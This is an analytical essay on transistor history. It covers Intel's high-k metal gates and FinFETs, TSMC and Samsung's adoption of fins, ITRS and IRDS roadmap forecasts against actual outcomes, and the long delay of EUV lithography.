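The formula also leaves out the difficulty of finding a usable material. Intel's researchers tested oxides of aluminium, titanium, tantalum, hafnium, zirconium and lanthanum, among others, and for two years all of them worked poorly. Charge collected in tiny gaps at the surface of the insulator, so a test capacitor behaved differently each time it was charged. The researchers solved this with atomic layer deposition, which builds a film one layer of atoms at a time.

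### Why the gate had to be metal

Since the late 1960s, manufacturers had made gates from polysilicon, which is silicon composed of many small crystals. The first transistors that combined a polysilicon gate with a high-k insulator performed worse than ordinary ones, for two reasons that Bohr and colleagues describe. First, charges inside a high-k material shift easily in an electric field, which is why its k is high, but they also vibrate, and the vibrations slow down electrons in the channel. Second, the boundary between polysilicon and the new insulator raised the voltage needed to switch the transistor on.

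A metal gate solved both problems. Metal has hundreds of times as many free electrons as polysilicon, and these electrons shield the channel from the vibrations. Metal also bonds better with the insulator.

Metal gates had another advantage that did not depend on the new insulator. As Intel's *High-k and Metal Gate Transistor Research* explains, polysilicon is a semiconductor, and a voltage on the gate drives the carriers out of a thin region next to the insulator. That region acts as extra insulation, which a metal gate does not have. This helps explain why the total electrical thickness in Intel's 45 nm transistors fell to about 0.7 times its earlier value, a normal step for one generation, even though the EOT fell only from about 1.2 to 1.0 nm.

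Each type of transistor needed its own metal, and many candidate metals could not withstand the heat that repairs the silicon after manufacturers add impurities to it. Intel therefore built every transistor with a temporary polysilicon gate, heated the wafer, removed the gate and filled the gap with metal. Many engineers at other companies thought this departed too far from normal practice.

The replacement-gate method also increased the strain in the silicon. *45nm High-k + Metal Gate Strain-Enhanced Transistors*, by Auth, Cappellani and colleagues, reports simulations in which removing the temporary gate increased the compression in a p-type channel by about 50 percent. The measured gains at 45 nm therefore combine the effects of strain and the new gate.

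### What improved at 45 nanometres

Intel launched its first 16 processors with high-k insulators and metal gates on 11 November 2007, according to its press release, *Sixteen Eco-Friendly, Faster and 'Cooler' Chips* (2007). In the release, Gordon Moore called the new materials "the biggest change in transistor technology" since the late 1960s. The table compares the results with earlier progress. The power figure comes from the press release, and the other results come from Mistry and colleagues.

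| Quantity | Change from 65 nm to 45 nm | Earlier pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Gate leakage, n-type | More than 25 times lower | Rising steeply until 2003 |
| Gate leakage, p-type | 1,000 times lower | Rising steeply until 2003 |
| Drive current, n-type | 12 percent higher | About 30 percent higher per generation |
| Drive current, p-type | 51 percent higher | About 30 percent higher per generation |
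| Gate delay | 23 percent better | 29 percent shorter under Dennard scaling |
| Switching power | About 30 percent lower | 49 percent lower under Dennard scaling |
| Transistor density | About 2 times higher | 2 times higher per generation |

Gate leakage clearly fell in a single step, by more than tenfold even according to Intel's more cautious public figure. The benefit to a whole chip was much smaller, because gate leakage was only one part of its power consumption. If it made up a tenth of the total, a 25-fold reduction would cut the chip's power by 9.6 percent, and a 1,000-fold reduction would cut it by just under 10 percent.

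The gain in speed was moderate. According to Bohr and colleagues, designers could have either 25 percent more drive current with the same subthreshold leakage between source and drain, or the same drive current with less than a fifth of the leakage. Earlier generations had offered 30 percent more drive current, but with about three times as much subthreshold leakage.

A rough calculation compares the two gains at constant leakage. If a fivefold change in leakage is worth 25 percent in current, a threefold change is worth about 17 percent. An ordinary generation's 30 percent gain then becomes 1.30/1.17 = 1.11, or 11 percent. The 25 percent gain of 2007 was about twice that, which is a small jump in level. Part of it may have made up for the 65 nm generation, in which the oxide had not become thinner.

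Much of the 23 percent improvement in gate delay came from strain rather than from high-k insulators. Auth and colleagues attributed 31 percentage points to stronger p-type transistors, 5 to stronger n-type transistors, and 2 to lower capacitance at the source and drain. Higher gate capacitance subtracted 8 points, because a gate that draws more charge takes longer to charge, and a lower supply voltage subtracted 7. The extra germanium and the removal of the temporary gate increased strain in the p-type transistors, making their holes 1.5 times as mobile as at 65 nm.

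In September 2006, *New Process Technologies*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory presentation by Keast, Chen and colleagues, suggested that a perfect high-k insulator would allow processor speeds to start rising again. High-k insulators did not restart that growth, because heat and subthreshold leakage still limited clock speeds.

Intel attributed the 30 percent reduction in switching power to smaller transistors, not to the new insulator. The supply voltage in its speed tests also fell from 1.2 to 1.1 volts, which by itself lowers switching energy (proportional to CV²) by 16 percent. The 30 percent reduction is close to the 32 percent drop in switching energy that Borkar and Chien later assumed for an ordinary generation after Dennard scaling ended, so switching power does not show a jump.

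Density stayed on its trend throughout. The next table gives the gate pitch in four Intel generations, with the 32 nm figure from Natarajan and colleagues. The last column gives the square of the ratio between successive pitches, which is how much density would rise if the transistors shrank equally in both directions.

| Generation | First production | Change in the transistor | Gate pitch | Implied density gain |
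|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2003 | Strained silicon | 320 nm | – |
| 65 nm | 2005 | More strain | 220 nm | 2.1 times |
| 45 nm | 2007 | High-k insulator and metal gate | 160 nm | 1.9 times |
| 32 nm | 2009 | Second version of both | 112.5 nm | 2.0 times |

The largest change of materials in forty years came with the smallest of the three gains. Intel also measures density by the area of a common memory cell, which shrank from 0.346 to 0.171 square micrometres between the 45 nm and 32 nm generations, again a factor of two.

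It is harder to say whether density would have stayed on trend without high-k. Bohr and colleagues wrote that the industry had been in danger of meeting the "showstopper" that would end Moore's law, but they acknowledged that Intel could have shrunk its transistors to 45 nm dimensions with the old materials. Such transistors would have worked little better than the previous ones and used more power. The old insulator therefore threatened density only in the longer run, since a chipmaker has less reason to pay for a new generation of factories if the chips are hardly faster and run hotter.

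**Cost.** The evidence of how the change affected cost is only indirect. Mistry and colleagues reported that the transistors needed the same number of masks (the templates for printing patterns on the wafer) as the 65 nm generation. The number of defects also reached a mature level two years after it had for the 65 nm process, which was Intel's normal interval.

### The roadmap's dates

The 2001 edition supplies some of the expected dates that IEEE left out of its later account of the roadmap's success.

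The ITRS estimated that low-power chips, mainly for portable devices, would need high-k insulators by around 2005 because those devices could tolerate leakage least. Zeitzoff and colleagues expected high-performance chips to follow shortly afterwards. The insulators actually arrived about two years later than the ITRS estimate, when Intel introduced them in processors for servers and high-end PCs. Designers of low-power chips may have been able to wait because they could keep a thicker oxide and accept slower transistors.

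The ITRS estimate of about 2007 for metal gates was correct. The ITRS had also recognised that polysilicon gates would cancel the benefits of a high-k insulator. If metal gates and high-k insulators had to be introduced together, the later date was the realistic one for both.

The roadmap included strained silicon but placed it too late. It listed strained layers among the challenges beyond 2007, at least four years later than Intel began using them. The 1999 edition had already mentioned high-mobility silicon-germanium layers as a possible solution.

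The dimensions in the 2001 tables were too ambitious. For 2007, the tables listed a gate length of 25 nm and a processor half-pitch of 65 nm. Intel's 45 nm transistors had 35 nm gates, and the half-pitch of the tightest wiring was 80 nm, the value ITRS had listed for 2005. Density could therefore be behind the roadmap while still following its historical trend.

High-k arrived later still by the roadmap's own definition, because ITRS counted a technology as in production only when two companies were making it in volume. Semiconductor Today reported in January 2007 that IBM, working with AMD, Sony and Toshiba, had also developed a high-k gate. But that same month Bohr, Mistry and Smith (2007) predicted in *Intel Demonstrates High-k + Metal Gate Transistor Breakthrough on 45 nm Microprocessors* that no competitor would have high-k with metal gates before the 32 nm generation. Chen, Chowdhury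 and colleagues (2008), from a group that included IBM, Samsung and Freescale, demonstrated a low-power 32 nm process with both. Haavind reported in *Steady progress reported on HK+MG for ≤32nm* that chipmakers at the 2008 IEDM conference were still trying many different approaches. The change that was sudden at Intel therefore took several years across the industry.

Intel's forecast was better than the roadmap's. In November 2003, after about seven years of research, it announced that it had found suitable materials and believed they could be in production in 2007. Outsiders remained doubtful as the date approached. In 2006, Keast and colleagues thought that high-k could save the day "if not tomorrow, maybe in 10 years". By then Intel had made working memory chips with more than a billion of the new transistors, and it began selling processors with them 14 months later.

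## FinFETs, 2011–2015

High-k insulators stopped most of the current leaking through the gate, but some still leaked underneath it, from source to drain, and shorter gates made this leakage harder to control. In 2011 Intel began making transistors whose channel stands upright as a thin fin, with the gate on three sides. They used less than half the power of the previous generation at the same speed. They were up to 37 percent faster at low voltage, but only 18 percent faster at the voltage of a fast desktop processor. TSMC and Samsung adopted fins about four years later and gained little density from them.

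### Short-channel effects

In a long transistor, the gate alone sets the height of the energy barrier between source and channel, because the drain is too far away to affect it. If the gate is short enough, the electric field from the drain's voltage reaches the barrier and lowers it too, so current leaks even when the gate is off. Engineers call this drain-induced barrier lowering and measure it as the drop in threshold voltage for each volt on the drain.

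ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2007) specified a flat transistor with a 25 nm gate for that year and put the drop in its threshold voltage at more than 340 millivolts for each volt on the drain. If leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold drops, one volt on the drain multiplies leakage by 10^3.4, or about 2,500. Intel's 2007 transistors had 35 nm gates, so the problem was less severe in practice than in the roadmap's model.

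The usual defence was to add more impurity atoms to the channel, which shield it from the drain's field. ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (2005) lists the drawbacks. The impurities slow the charge carriers, and at high concentrations they let electrons tunnel from the drain into the silicon below. A tiny channel also contains so few impurity atoms that their number varies noticeably by chance. The 2007 tables called for about 8 × 10^18 atoms per cubic centimetre under a 14 nm gate by 2012. A piece of channel 14 nm long, 14 nm wide and 10 nm deep would then hold about 16 atoms. The typical random variation is the square root of that number, which is four atoms, or 25 percent, so neighbouring transistors would switch on at different voltages.

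### How a fin restores control

Changing a transistor's shape can keep the drain's field from reaching the source, with fewer impurities in the channel. Wong (2002), then at IBM, recommended adding a second gate or using a very thin layer of silicon, so that the field ends on a gate first. In a FinFET, the gate covers both sides and the top of a narrow fin, so all of the channel is close to the gate. ITRS's models made the fin about 0.6 times as wide as the gate is long. Such a channel needs few impurities, and the metal gate, which FinFETs kept from the high-k generation, sets the threshold voltage instead.

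The fin also makes the transistor switch off more sharply. In a flat transistor, the silicon below the channel acts as a second capacitor and takes up part of the gate's influence. If C_g is the capacitance of the gate and C_d that of the silicon below, the voltage needed for a tenfold change in leakage at room temperature is

S = 60 mV × (1 + C_d/C_g).

When a FinFET is off, its gate clears the whole fin of mobile charge, which makes C_d very small. S then approaches 60 millivolts but can't go lower, so the FinFET did not remove the physical limit that had ended Dennard scaling.

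Suppose S falls from 100 to 75 millivolts. The flat transistor needs a threshold of 400 millivolts to cut the current 10,000-fold between the threshold and zero volts, while the FinFET needs only 300. Designers can keep the old threshold and have less leakage, or lower both the threshold and the supply voltage.

A fin also carries more current for the space it takes up, because current flows along its sides as well as its top. A fin 30 nm tall and 10 nm wide has 70 nm of channel width. With one fin every 60 nm, that is a sixth more than a flat channel would have in the same space. Nanosheet transistors later extended the gate to all four sides of the channel.

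### From Berkeley to Intel's factories

Digh Hisamoto and colleagues at Hitachi built a transistor with an upright channel in 1989. In the late 1990s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by Chenming Hu, Tsu-Jae King and Jeffrey Bokor, developed the design into a transistor they named the FinFET. Hisamoto worked with them as a visiting researcher. The group demonstrated an n-type version in 1998 and a p-type version in 1999.

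Intel disclosed its own version, the Tri-Gate transistor, in 2002. By 2006 it had combined the fin with strained silicon and a high-k insulator, and it reported that these transistors offered either 45 percent more drive current than its 65 nm transistors or one-fiftieth of the leakage when off. In September 2009 it demonstrated a 22 nm memory chip with more than 2.9 billion transistors. Intel planned to start producing processors with Tri-Gate transistors in the second half of 2011, and they went on sale in April 2012, about 14 years after the first Berkeley device.

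According to Real World Tech's *Intel's 22nm Tri-Gate Transistors*, Intel also considered two alternatives to fins, ordinary flat transistors (a low-risk fallback with much smaller gains) and flat transistors in a very thin layer of silicon on top of an insulator. Bohr and Mistry (2011), in *Intel's Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology*, estimated that the special wafers for the thin layer would add about 10 percent to the cost of the process, compared with 2 to 3 percent for fins.

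### The gains at 22 nanometres

The table compares Intel's 22 nm FinFETs with its 32 nm flat transistors. The figures come from Bohr and Mistry, except for the relative voltage and the 1-volt condition, which come from AnandTech's *Intel Announces first 22nm 3D Tri-Gate Transistors, Shipping in 2H 2011*.

| Quantity | Change from 32 nm to 22 nm |
|---|---|
| Speed at low voltage | 37 percent higher |
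| Speed at 1 volt | 18 percent higher |
| Supply voltage at equal speed | 0.2 volts lower, or 75 to 80 percent of the old value |
| Active power at equal speed | More than 50 percent lower |

The gain in speed depends on the supply voltage because a transistor's current depends on its overdrive, the amount by which the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. In the example above, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.3 volts. At a supply of 0.7 volts, this raises the overdrive from 0.3 to 0.4 volts, a gain in current of 33 percent if current is proportional to overdrive. At 1 volt, the overdrive rises from 0.6 to 0.7 volts, a gain of only 17 percent. These thresholds are illustrative, but the results are close to Intel's 37 and 18 percent.

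Fast desktop processors run near 1 volt, where the gain was smallest, so FinFETs did little to raise clock speeds. Phones and laptops benefited more, as did any chip designed to trade speed for lower power.

Most of the power saving came from the lower voltage. Switching energy is proportional to CV², so reducing the supply voltage to 75 to 80 percent of its former value saves 36 to 44 percent of that energy. The lower capacitance of smaller transistors can account for the rest.

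In Intel's announcement, Mark Bohr said that the savings in voltage and power went well beyond the usual gain of a new generation. Intel's record supports him on power, since switching power had fallen by only about 30 percent at 45 nm. But ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) set a goal of cutting power by at least 50 percent in every generation. Intel's saving was therefore a jump in level compared with its recent progress, but ordinary by the roadmap's standard. The 37 percent speed gain is also less remarkable against the older trend, since it equals two years of growth at ITRS's former rate of 17 percent a year.

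These comparisons combine the effects of the fin and an ordinary shrink. Bohr and Mistry's charts included a hypothetical 22 nm flat transistor, which was somewhat faster than the 32 nm one but still slow at low voltage, so the fin itself contributed less than the headline figures. All the figures come from Intel, whose press release qualified the largest one with "up to".

### The second generation

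Intel's 14 nm process used an improved version of the 22 nm fin. Holt's *Moore's Law* (2016), a conference paper by the head of Intel's manufacturing group, reports that drive current was 15 percent higher in n-type transistors and 41 percent higher in p-type ones than at 22 nm. Air gaps between some of the wires improved their capacitance by 17 percent. Fin spacing shrank to 42 nm, 0.7 times its previous value, in line with the historical trend.

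The increases in drive current resemble the 12 and 51 percent increases of 2007, when high-k insulators and metal gates arrived. The comparison is rough because test conditions differ between generations, but a generation that only refined an existing structure gained about as much current as one that replaced the gate's materials.

Holt also credits the fin with reducing random variation between transistors, a benefit that ITRS had expected in 2005. This variation had been getting worse until the change to fins reversed the trend at 22 nm. The improvement continued at 14 nm and allowed memory cells to work at a lower minimum voltage.

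Holt said that the cost per square millimetre of chip was rising faster than before, but density had recently risen faster than its historical rate, so the cost per transistor kept falling on trend. He attributed the extra density partly to 3D transistors and partly to changes in layout rules and lithography.

But Intel's schedule slipped. In 2011 Bohr and Mistry expected production to begin at 14 nm in 2013 and at 10 nm in 2015, but in February 2016 Holt was still presenting 14 nm as the current process. When generations arrive further apart, annual growth slows even if each generation brings the usual gain.

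### The roadmap's dates

ITRS expected transistors to change structure twice, first to a flat transistor in a very thin silicon layer on an insulator, and then to one with several gates, such as a FinFET. A summary of the 2003 edition from JEITA, the Japanese electronics trade association, dates the thin layer to "2008 or so" and multiple gates to after that. Later dates, which apply to high-performance chips, come from the 2005 and 2007 chapters and the 2009 and 2011 editions of ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures*.

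| Edition | Thin silicon on insulator | Multiple gates |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | About 2008 | Later than 2008 |
| 2005 | 2008 | 2011 |
| 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
| 2009 | 2013 | 2015 |
| 2011 | 2013 | 2015 |
| What happened | Intel skipped this step | 2011 at Intel, about 2015 at TSMC and Samsung |

In 2005, ITRS predicted that FinFETs would arrive in 2011, the year Intel began producing them. In 2009, it moved the date to 2015. It kept that date in 2011, although Intel had announced its plans that May.

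The delay followed from a correction to the roadmap's gate lengths. Surveys had shown that companies were shortening gates more slowly than ITRS had assumed, so in 2008 it pushed back its gate lengths by three to five years. It also lowered its target for annual growth in transistor speed from 17 to 13 percent. The gate length listed for 2009 rose from 20 nm in the 2007 edition to 29 nm in the 2009 edition. Flat transistors work better with longer gates, so under the roadmap's models, FinFETs were no longer needed as early. Intel adopted them anyway, and emphasised lower voltage and power in its presentation.

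By ITRS's own rule that two companies must be in volume production, 2015 was about right, and the 2005 and 2007 editions were four years too early. But 2011 was the better guide to what the leading company could do, while 2015 was the better guide to what most customers could buy.

ITRS also estimated how much FinFETs would help. Its 2007 tables list the theoretical switching rate of a single transistor, which is far higher than any processor's clock speed. For 2011, they list 2,326 GHz for a flat transistor and 2,941 GHz for a double-gate one, which is 26 percent faster. ITRS also expected the double-gate transistor to leak about a quarter as much. It expected the flat transistor's speed to grow by only about 7 percent a year in 2011 and 2012. If that speed instead grew by 17 percent a year from its 2007 value of 1,563 GHz, it would reach 2,929 GHz in 2011, almost exactly the double-gate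 figure.

ITRS therefore expected speed to stay on its earlier trend with FinFETs, without jumping above it, and to fall below that trend with flat transistors. The projection matches the trend closely partly because the writers chose the transistor's other properties to meet the 17 percent target.

### TSMC and Samsung

Intel shrank its transistors and added fins in the same generation. TSMC and Samsung, which make chips for other companies, took two steps. They first moved to 20 nm processes with flat transistors. They then added fins in processes that TSMC named 16 nm and Samsung named 14 nm, but largely kept the 20 nm wiring.

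The new chips were faster and used less power, but density rose little, because transistors can't move much closer together if the wires that connect them stay where they are. If the node names had been real dimensions, a shrink from 20 to 16 nm would have raised density by a factor of (20/16)² = 1.6, and one from 20 to 14 nm by a factor of 2.0.

This sequence separates two effects that Intel's generation combined. Fins improved speed and energy use, while density depended mainly on how finely factories could print wires. The sequence also affects cost, because if density hardly changes, almost any increase in wafer price makes each transistor more expensive. Intel, by contrast, could spread the 2 to 3 percent cost of its fins over many more transistors.

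### The 2013 area model

In 2013 ITRS changed the way it calculated chip area, to allow for fins. Its model multiplies the square of the half-pitch of the lowest wiring layer, F, by a number called the A-factor:

area = A × F².

The A-factor of a simple two-input logic gate fell from 175 to 155, which raises density by 13 percent at a fixed F. The calculation in *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* shows that the fins did not save this space. Let P be the full pitch of the lowest wiring layer, so P = 2F. Both versions of the gate are 4.5P wide, and their height is measured in tracks of the second wiring layer.

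- The flat version has 8 tracks of 1.25P each, so its area is 4.5P × 10P = 45P², or 180F².
- The FinFET version has 9 tracks of 1P each, so its area is 4.5P × 9P = 40.5P², or 162F².

ITRS then adjusted the two results to 175 and 155 to fit real chips. The FinFET version is one track taller because it has to hold eight fins and their connections. The whole saving comes from assuming that the second wiring layer is as fine as the first. With that wiring, the flat version would take up only 4.5P × 8P = 36P², or 144F².

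Measurements are consistent with this. Reports from Chipworks, an analysis firm that took apart chips from several companies, showed that the A-factor of logic fell gradually after the 65 nm generation, reaching 155 at the foundries' 20 nm generation, which still had flat transistors. The model therefore implies that a foundry gained no logic density by adding fins to its 20 nm wiring. The A-factor of a memory cell stayed at 60. Fins come only in whole numbers, which gives designers of memory cells fewer transistor sizes.

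ITRS also raised the half-pitch for 2013 from 27 nm to 40 nm, which had a much larger effect than the change in the A-factor. The projected area of a logic gate for that year rose from 175 × 27² to 155 × 40² square nanometres, or from 0.13 to 0.25 square micrometres. This nearly halved the projected logic density, despite the lower A-factor.

ITRS also found that density in finished products had risen only 1.6-fold per generation since 2008, instead of doubling, as the trend called for. Over three generations, that gives a factor of 4.1 instead of 8. The slowdown began three years before the first FinFETs, so they did not cause it. Holt reported that density was rising faster than usual, but he was describing Intel's manufacturing processes, whereas the ITRS figure comes from finished chips, in which designers also leave spare room to guard against defects and variation.

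## The forecast that shrinking would end in 2021, and the long wait for EUV

The last ITRS edition, dated 2015, projected that the gates of logic transistors would stop getting shorter in about 2021. Later roadmaps moved that date to about 2024, then to about 2028, and by 2025 they had moved it into the 2030s. Density kept rising in the meantime, increasingly because designers found tighter layouts. Further shrinking depended on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which had been on the industry's roadmaps since 2001 but reached volume production only in 2019.

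### Why the roadmap set a floor

The 2013 edition forecast that gates would keep shrinking until 2028, the last year in the tables of ITRS's *Lithography* (2013). The 2015 edition forecast that shrinking would end about seven years sooner.

Even the 2015 edition forecast that some dimensions would keep shrinking after others stopped. ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) lists a half-pitch for the finest logic wiring of 26 nm in 2015 and 6 nm in 2024, where it stays until 2030. It shows the half-pitch of DRAM, computers' main memory, still falling in 2030.

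IRDS's *More Moore White Paper* (2016) put the shortest practical gate at about 12 nm. With a shorter gate, the drain's electric field would reach the source, as it had in the flat transistors used before fins. A thinner fin would restore the gate's control, but fins were already nearly as thin as factories could reliably make them.

Neighbouring gates must also leave room between them for a contact, the metal plug that carries current into and out of the transistor. A narrower contact has a higher resistance, and resistance outside the channel was already reducing transistors' current by 40 percent or more from its ideal value. IRDS therefore reserved about 11 nm for the contact and set the smallest gate pitch at 24 nm. A 12 nm gate and an 11 nm contact would leave only 1 nm for insulation. The 24 nm pitch seems to make sense only for the vertical transistors that IRDS then expected, in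 which current flows upwards and the gate's length takes up no chip area.

Wires were another obstacle, because their resistance rises steeply as they narrow. The white paper projected that a logic circuit would become 22 percent faster with each generation if its wires were ignored, but only 9 percent faster if its signals travelled through the finest ones.

Shrinking also had to save enough money to cover the cost of developing the new process. The ITRS goals allowed a wafer to cost 25 percent more when a chip's area halved, which would make each chip 37.5 percent cheaper. If extra printing steps raise the wafer's cost by 60 percent instead, the saving per chip falls to 20 percent.

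### "CMOS ends"

News reports overstated these limits on dimensions. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, a press story about the white paper reposted by Design & Reuse, accurately quotes the passage on gate length and contacts, but the passage doesn't support the headline. The white paper predicted that FinFETs would give way to transistors with the gate on all sides, then to vertical ones, and finally to stacked layers of circuits. All of these are forms of CMOS. IRDS predicted that other kinds of devices would only supplement CMOS.

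Moore's law would have ended on this schedule only if nothing had replaced shrinking as a source of density. The replacement planned in the IRDS was late. The white paper forecast stacking after 2024, but the 2020 edition moved it to 2031. Vertical transistors were dropped from the roadmap. Density depended instead on better layouts and on how finely factories could print.

### What limits the size of a printed line

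A lithography machine projects a reduced image of a mask onto a light-sensitive film, called the resist, on the wafer. The smallest half-pitch it can print is

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA.

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. The numerical aperture, NA, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. The factor k₁ covers everything else, such as resist quality and how the machine lights the mask.

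In a single exposure, k₁ cannot fall below 0.25. A mask with parallel lines splits the light into several beams, which spread further apart as the lines get finer. The lens has to gather at least two neighbouring beams to form an image of the lines. For lines with a pitch p on the wafer, these beams are λ/p apart, measured on the same scale as NA. The lens spans 2 × NA from edge to edge, so the smallest pitch is λ/(2 × NA) and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × λ/NA.

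From the 2000s, the industry's best machines used light of 193 nm and filled the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, which raised NA to 1.35. Their theoretical limit is a half-pitch of 0.25 × 193/1.35 = 35.7 nm. ITRS puts the practical limit at about 40 nm, because any closer to the theoretical limit, small errors in focus or exposure ruin the pattern and the machine cannot print line ends or bends. The finest wiring in one version of Intel's 22 nm process had a half-pitch of 40 nm.

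EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The table compares the machines. Its 13 nm figure comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*, and its 8 nm figure comes from *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, a newsletter post about the Belgian research centre imec.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Limit at k₁ = 0.25 | Practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm with water | 193 nm | 1.35 | 35.7 nm | About 40 nm |
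| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10.2 nm | 13 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 6.1 nm | 8 nm |

The wavelength fell by a factor of 14, but the practical limit improved only about threefold, because EUV optics gather a much narrower cone of light.

### Multiple patterning

While chipmakers waited for EUV, they printed lines finer than 40 nm with the old light by patterning each layer in several steps. In one method, the factory prints and etches every other line using one mask, then the lines in between using a second. Any misalignment between the two exposures makes the gaps between lines uneven.

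The other method, self-aligned double patterning, avoids this problem. The factory prints lines at twice the final pitch, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves two strips of film, one from each side, which doubles the number of lines in the same space. Repeating the procedure doubles the number again. According to ITRS, the first round reduces the practical limit from 40 nm to 20 nm, and the second reduces it to 10 nm.

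Self-aligned patterning produces only long parallel lines, which the factory has to cut into useful pieces with further masks and exposures. Contact holes are harder still, because double patterning reduces their pitch by only about 30 percent and quadruple patterning by about 50 percent. Every added step costs money and can introduce errors.

These limits make the choice of tool discrete. A layer at 40 nm needs one exposure, but a slightly finer one needs two. ITRS noted that designers stayed just above such a "cliff" where they could, and crossed it only when a new generation brought a large enough improvement.

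Quadruple patterning with pre-EUV light can print 10 nm lines, finer than the 13 nm lines of a single EUV exposure, so EUV could not produce a jump in the smallest possible half-pitch. Its advantages were fewer steps and more freedom in the shape of the wiring. IRDS's *Lithography* (2020) records that manufacturers made 7 nm chips with both methods.

### EUV's eighteen years on the roadmap

Nearly all materials absorb EUV light, including air and glass, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror also absorbs some of the light, so the source must be very powerful, and it proved the hardest part to build.

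*ITRS lithography roadmap* (Neisser and Wurm, 2015) says EUV was the leading candidate to succeed ordinary light in 2011, and attributes its delay to slow improvement in the machines' productivity and availability. In 2013, the light sources were still so weak that engineers could do little more than test the tools. By 2015, customers were processing several hundred wafers a day, but the average machine was available only 55 to 60 percent of the time.

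In 2015, after the industry had spent most of two decades waiting for EUV, ITRS projected that the technology could be ready for the "7 nm" generation in 2018. This was nearly right. Samsung and TSMC introduced EUV at 7 nm in 2018, with machines that could process 135 to 145 wafers an hour, and volume production followed in 2019. ITRS also correctly expected chipmakers to use EUV early for contact holes, where it replaced the most steps.

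In New Electronics' *The big squeeze*, Gargini said EUV had done a great deal to hold down the cost of chipmaking. But IRDS's *Lithography & Patterning* (2023) concluded that factories would keep using multiple patterning alongside EUV, and that they would probably need to expose some layers twice even with EUV.

High-NA machines, which have a wider aperture, also arrived later than forecast. ITRS estimated in 2015 that they could be in manufacturing by 2021, but the first one shipped in December 2023. The 2020 IRDS had placed them in its 2025 generation. Tom's Hardware's *Imec patterns first logic and DRAM transistors using High-NA litho tools* reports that imec used one to print metal lines 9.5 nm wide in a single exposure. Chipmakers still disagree about when the machines will be worth their price. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, imec and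 Intel expect to use them for the 1.4 nm generation, but TSMC does not.

### How the end date moved

The half-pitch of the finest logic wiring is the easiest dimension to follow through the editions. The last row of the table comes from the late 2025 LessWrong post *the pace of progress 4 years later*. The post doesn't name the edition it used, but IEEE had by then published a 2024 edition and a 2025 update.

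| Roadmap | 12 nm | 10 nm | 8 nm | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS, 2015 edition | 2019 | 2021 | Between 2021 and 2024 | 6 nm in 2024 |
| IRDS, 2020 edition | 2022 | 2025 | 2028 | 8 nm in 2028 |
| IRDS, as of late 2025 | – | – | 2033 | 7 nm in 2034 |

In every row, 8 nm lies roughly seven to nine years after the edition's date. Over ten years of editions, the target date for 8 nm slipped by about ten years. The final value did not become finer, so the later dates mean that engineers expected to take longer to reach about the same size, not that they had found a way to shrink further.

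The expected pace of shrinking also fell. The 2015 edition projected that the half-pitch would shrink by about 15 percent a year until 2024, while the 2020 edition projected about 8 percent a year from 2018 to 2028. Each generation in the 2020 table reduces the half-pitch to about 0.8 of its previous value, compared with the traditional 0.7, even though EUV was already in use.

Even the 2020 figures may be a little early, because the lithography table lists 15 nm for 2020 but the executive summary of the same edition lists 18 nm for that year's generation. Both list 8 nm for 2028.

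Forecasts of transistor dimensions changed in the same direction. The 2016 white paper forecast that dimensions would level off around 2024, with gates about 12 nm long. The 2020 edition moved the 12 nm gate to 2028 and listed 14 nm for 2025. The smallest forecast gate pitch rose from 24 nm to 40 nm, probably in part because the roadmap no longer included vertical transistors.

The 2015 forecast was therefore wrong about both the end date and the shape of the curve. ITRS had expected a few more years of rapid shrinking and then a stop, but the later roadmaps show a long, gradual slowdown.

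Finer printing had become possible but expensive. For logic wiring, IRDS wrote in 2020 that the choice between high-NA machines and repeated exposures might depend more on cost than on what the machines could print. One reason for the expense is that an EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as a 193 nm photon, so the same amount of energy delivers only a fourteenth as many photons.

IRDS took 36 millijoules per square centimetre as the typical exposure for the 7 nm generation, which is about 24 photons per square nanometre. A square 18 nm wide receives about 7,900 photons, and one 8 nm wide receives about 1,600. Smaller counts vary proportionally more by chance, as with impurity atoms in a channel, so the typical variation grows from 1.1 to 2.5 percent, and more holes merge with their neighbours or fail to open.

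The remedy is more light. IRDS projected that the exposure would have to triple over four generations, and reported in 2023 that this was on track. With the same light source, a machine would have to expose each wafer for three times as long. Sources had reached 600 watts by 2023, and developers were working towards 1,000, which would offset only part of the increase.

### Tighter layouts or a plateau

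The LessWrong post quotes the roadmap's explanation: "Pitch scaling may be slowing down due to DTCO innovations and advanced packaging." DTCO, or design-technology co-optimisation, means developing the circuit layout and the manufacturing process together. This lets designers fit more logic gates into the same area without finer lines, for example by using fewer fins in each gate or moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one.

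On this account, the forecast was broadly right about dimensions, but people who read it as a forecast of density were wrong. Philip Wong, speaking as TSMC's chief scientist, made this case in Tech Design Forum's *3D integration technologies will blend says TSMC chief scientist*. He said density was still growing exponentially although gate pitch was not keeping up, because co-optimisation made up the difference. TSMC has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the roadmap tables also show pitches shrinking more slowly.

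Layout does not fully explain the delays, however. The gains from better layout and finer wiring multiply, so a chipmaker that could have both at a reasonable price would normally take both. The LessWrong post compares the delays in shrinking the half-pitch with the history of EUV, a difficult step that the industry repeatedly put off because a workaround was good enough. The post leaves open whether the delays show a plateau or a continuing supply of easier improvements.

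The roadmap's goals for a new generation also became much less ambitious. The table compares the goals in the last ITRS edition with the goals and forecasts in IRDS's 2020 chapter on logic and memory.

| Change per generation | Goal, 2015 | Goal, 2020 | Forecast, 2020–2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 30 percent higher | More than 15 percent higher | 1 percent lower, with wires |
| Energy per switching event | More than 50 percent lower | More than 30 percent lower | 11 percent lower |
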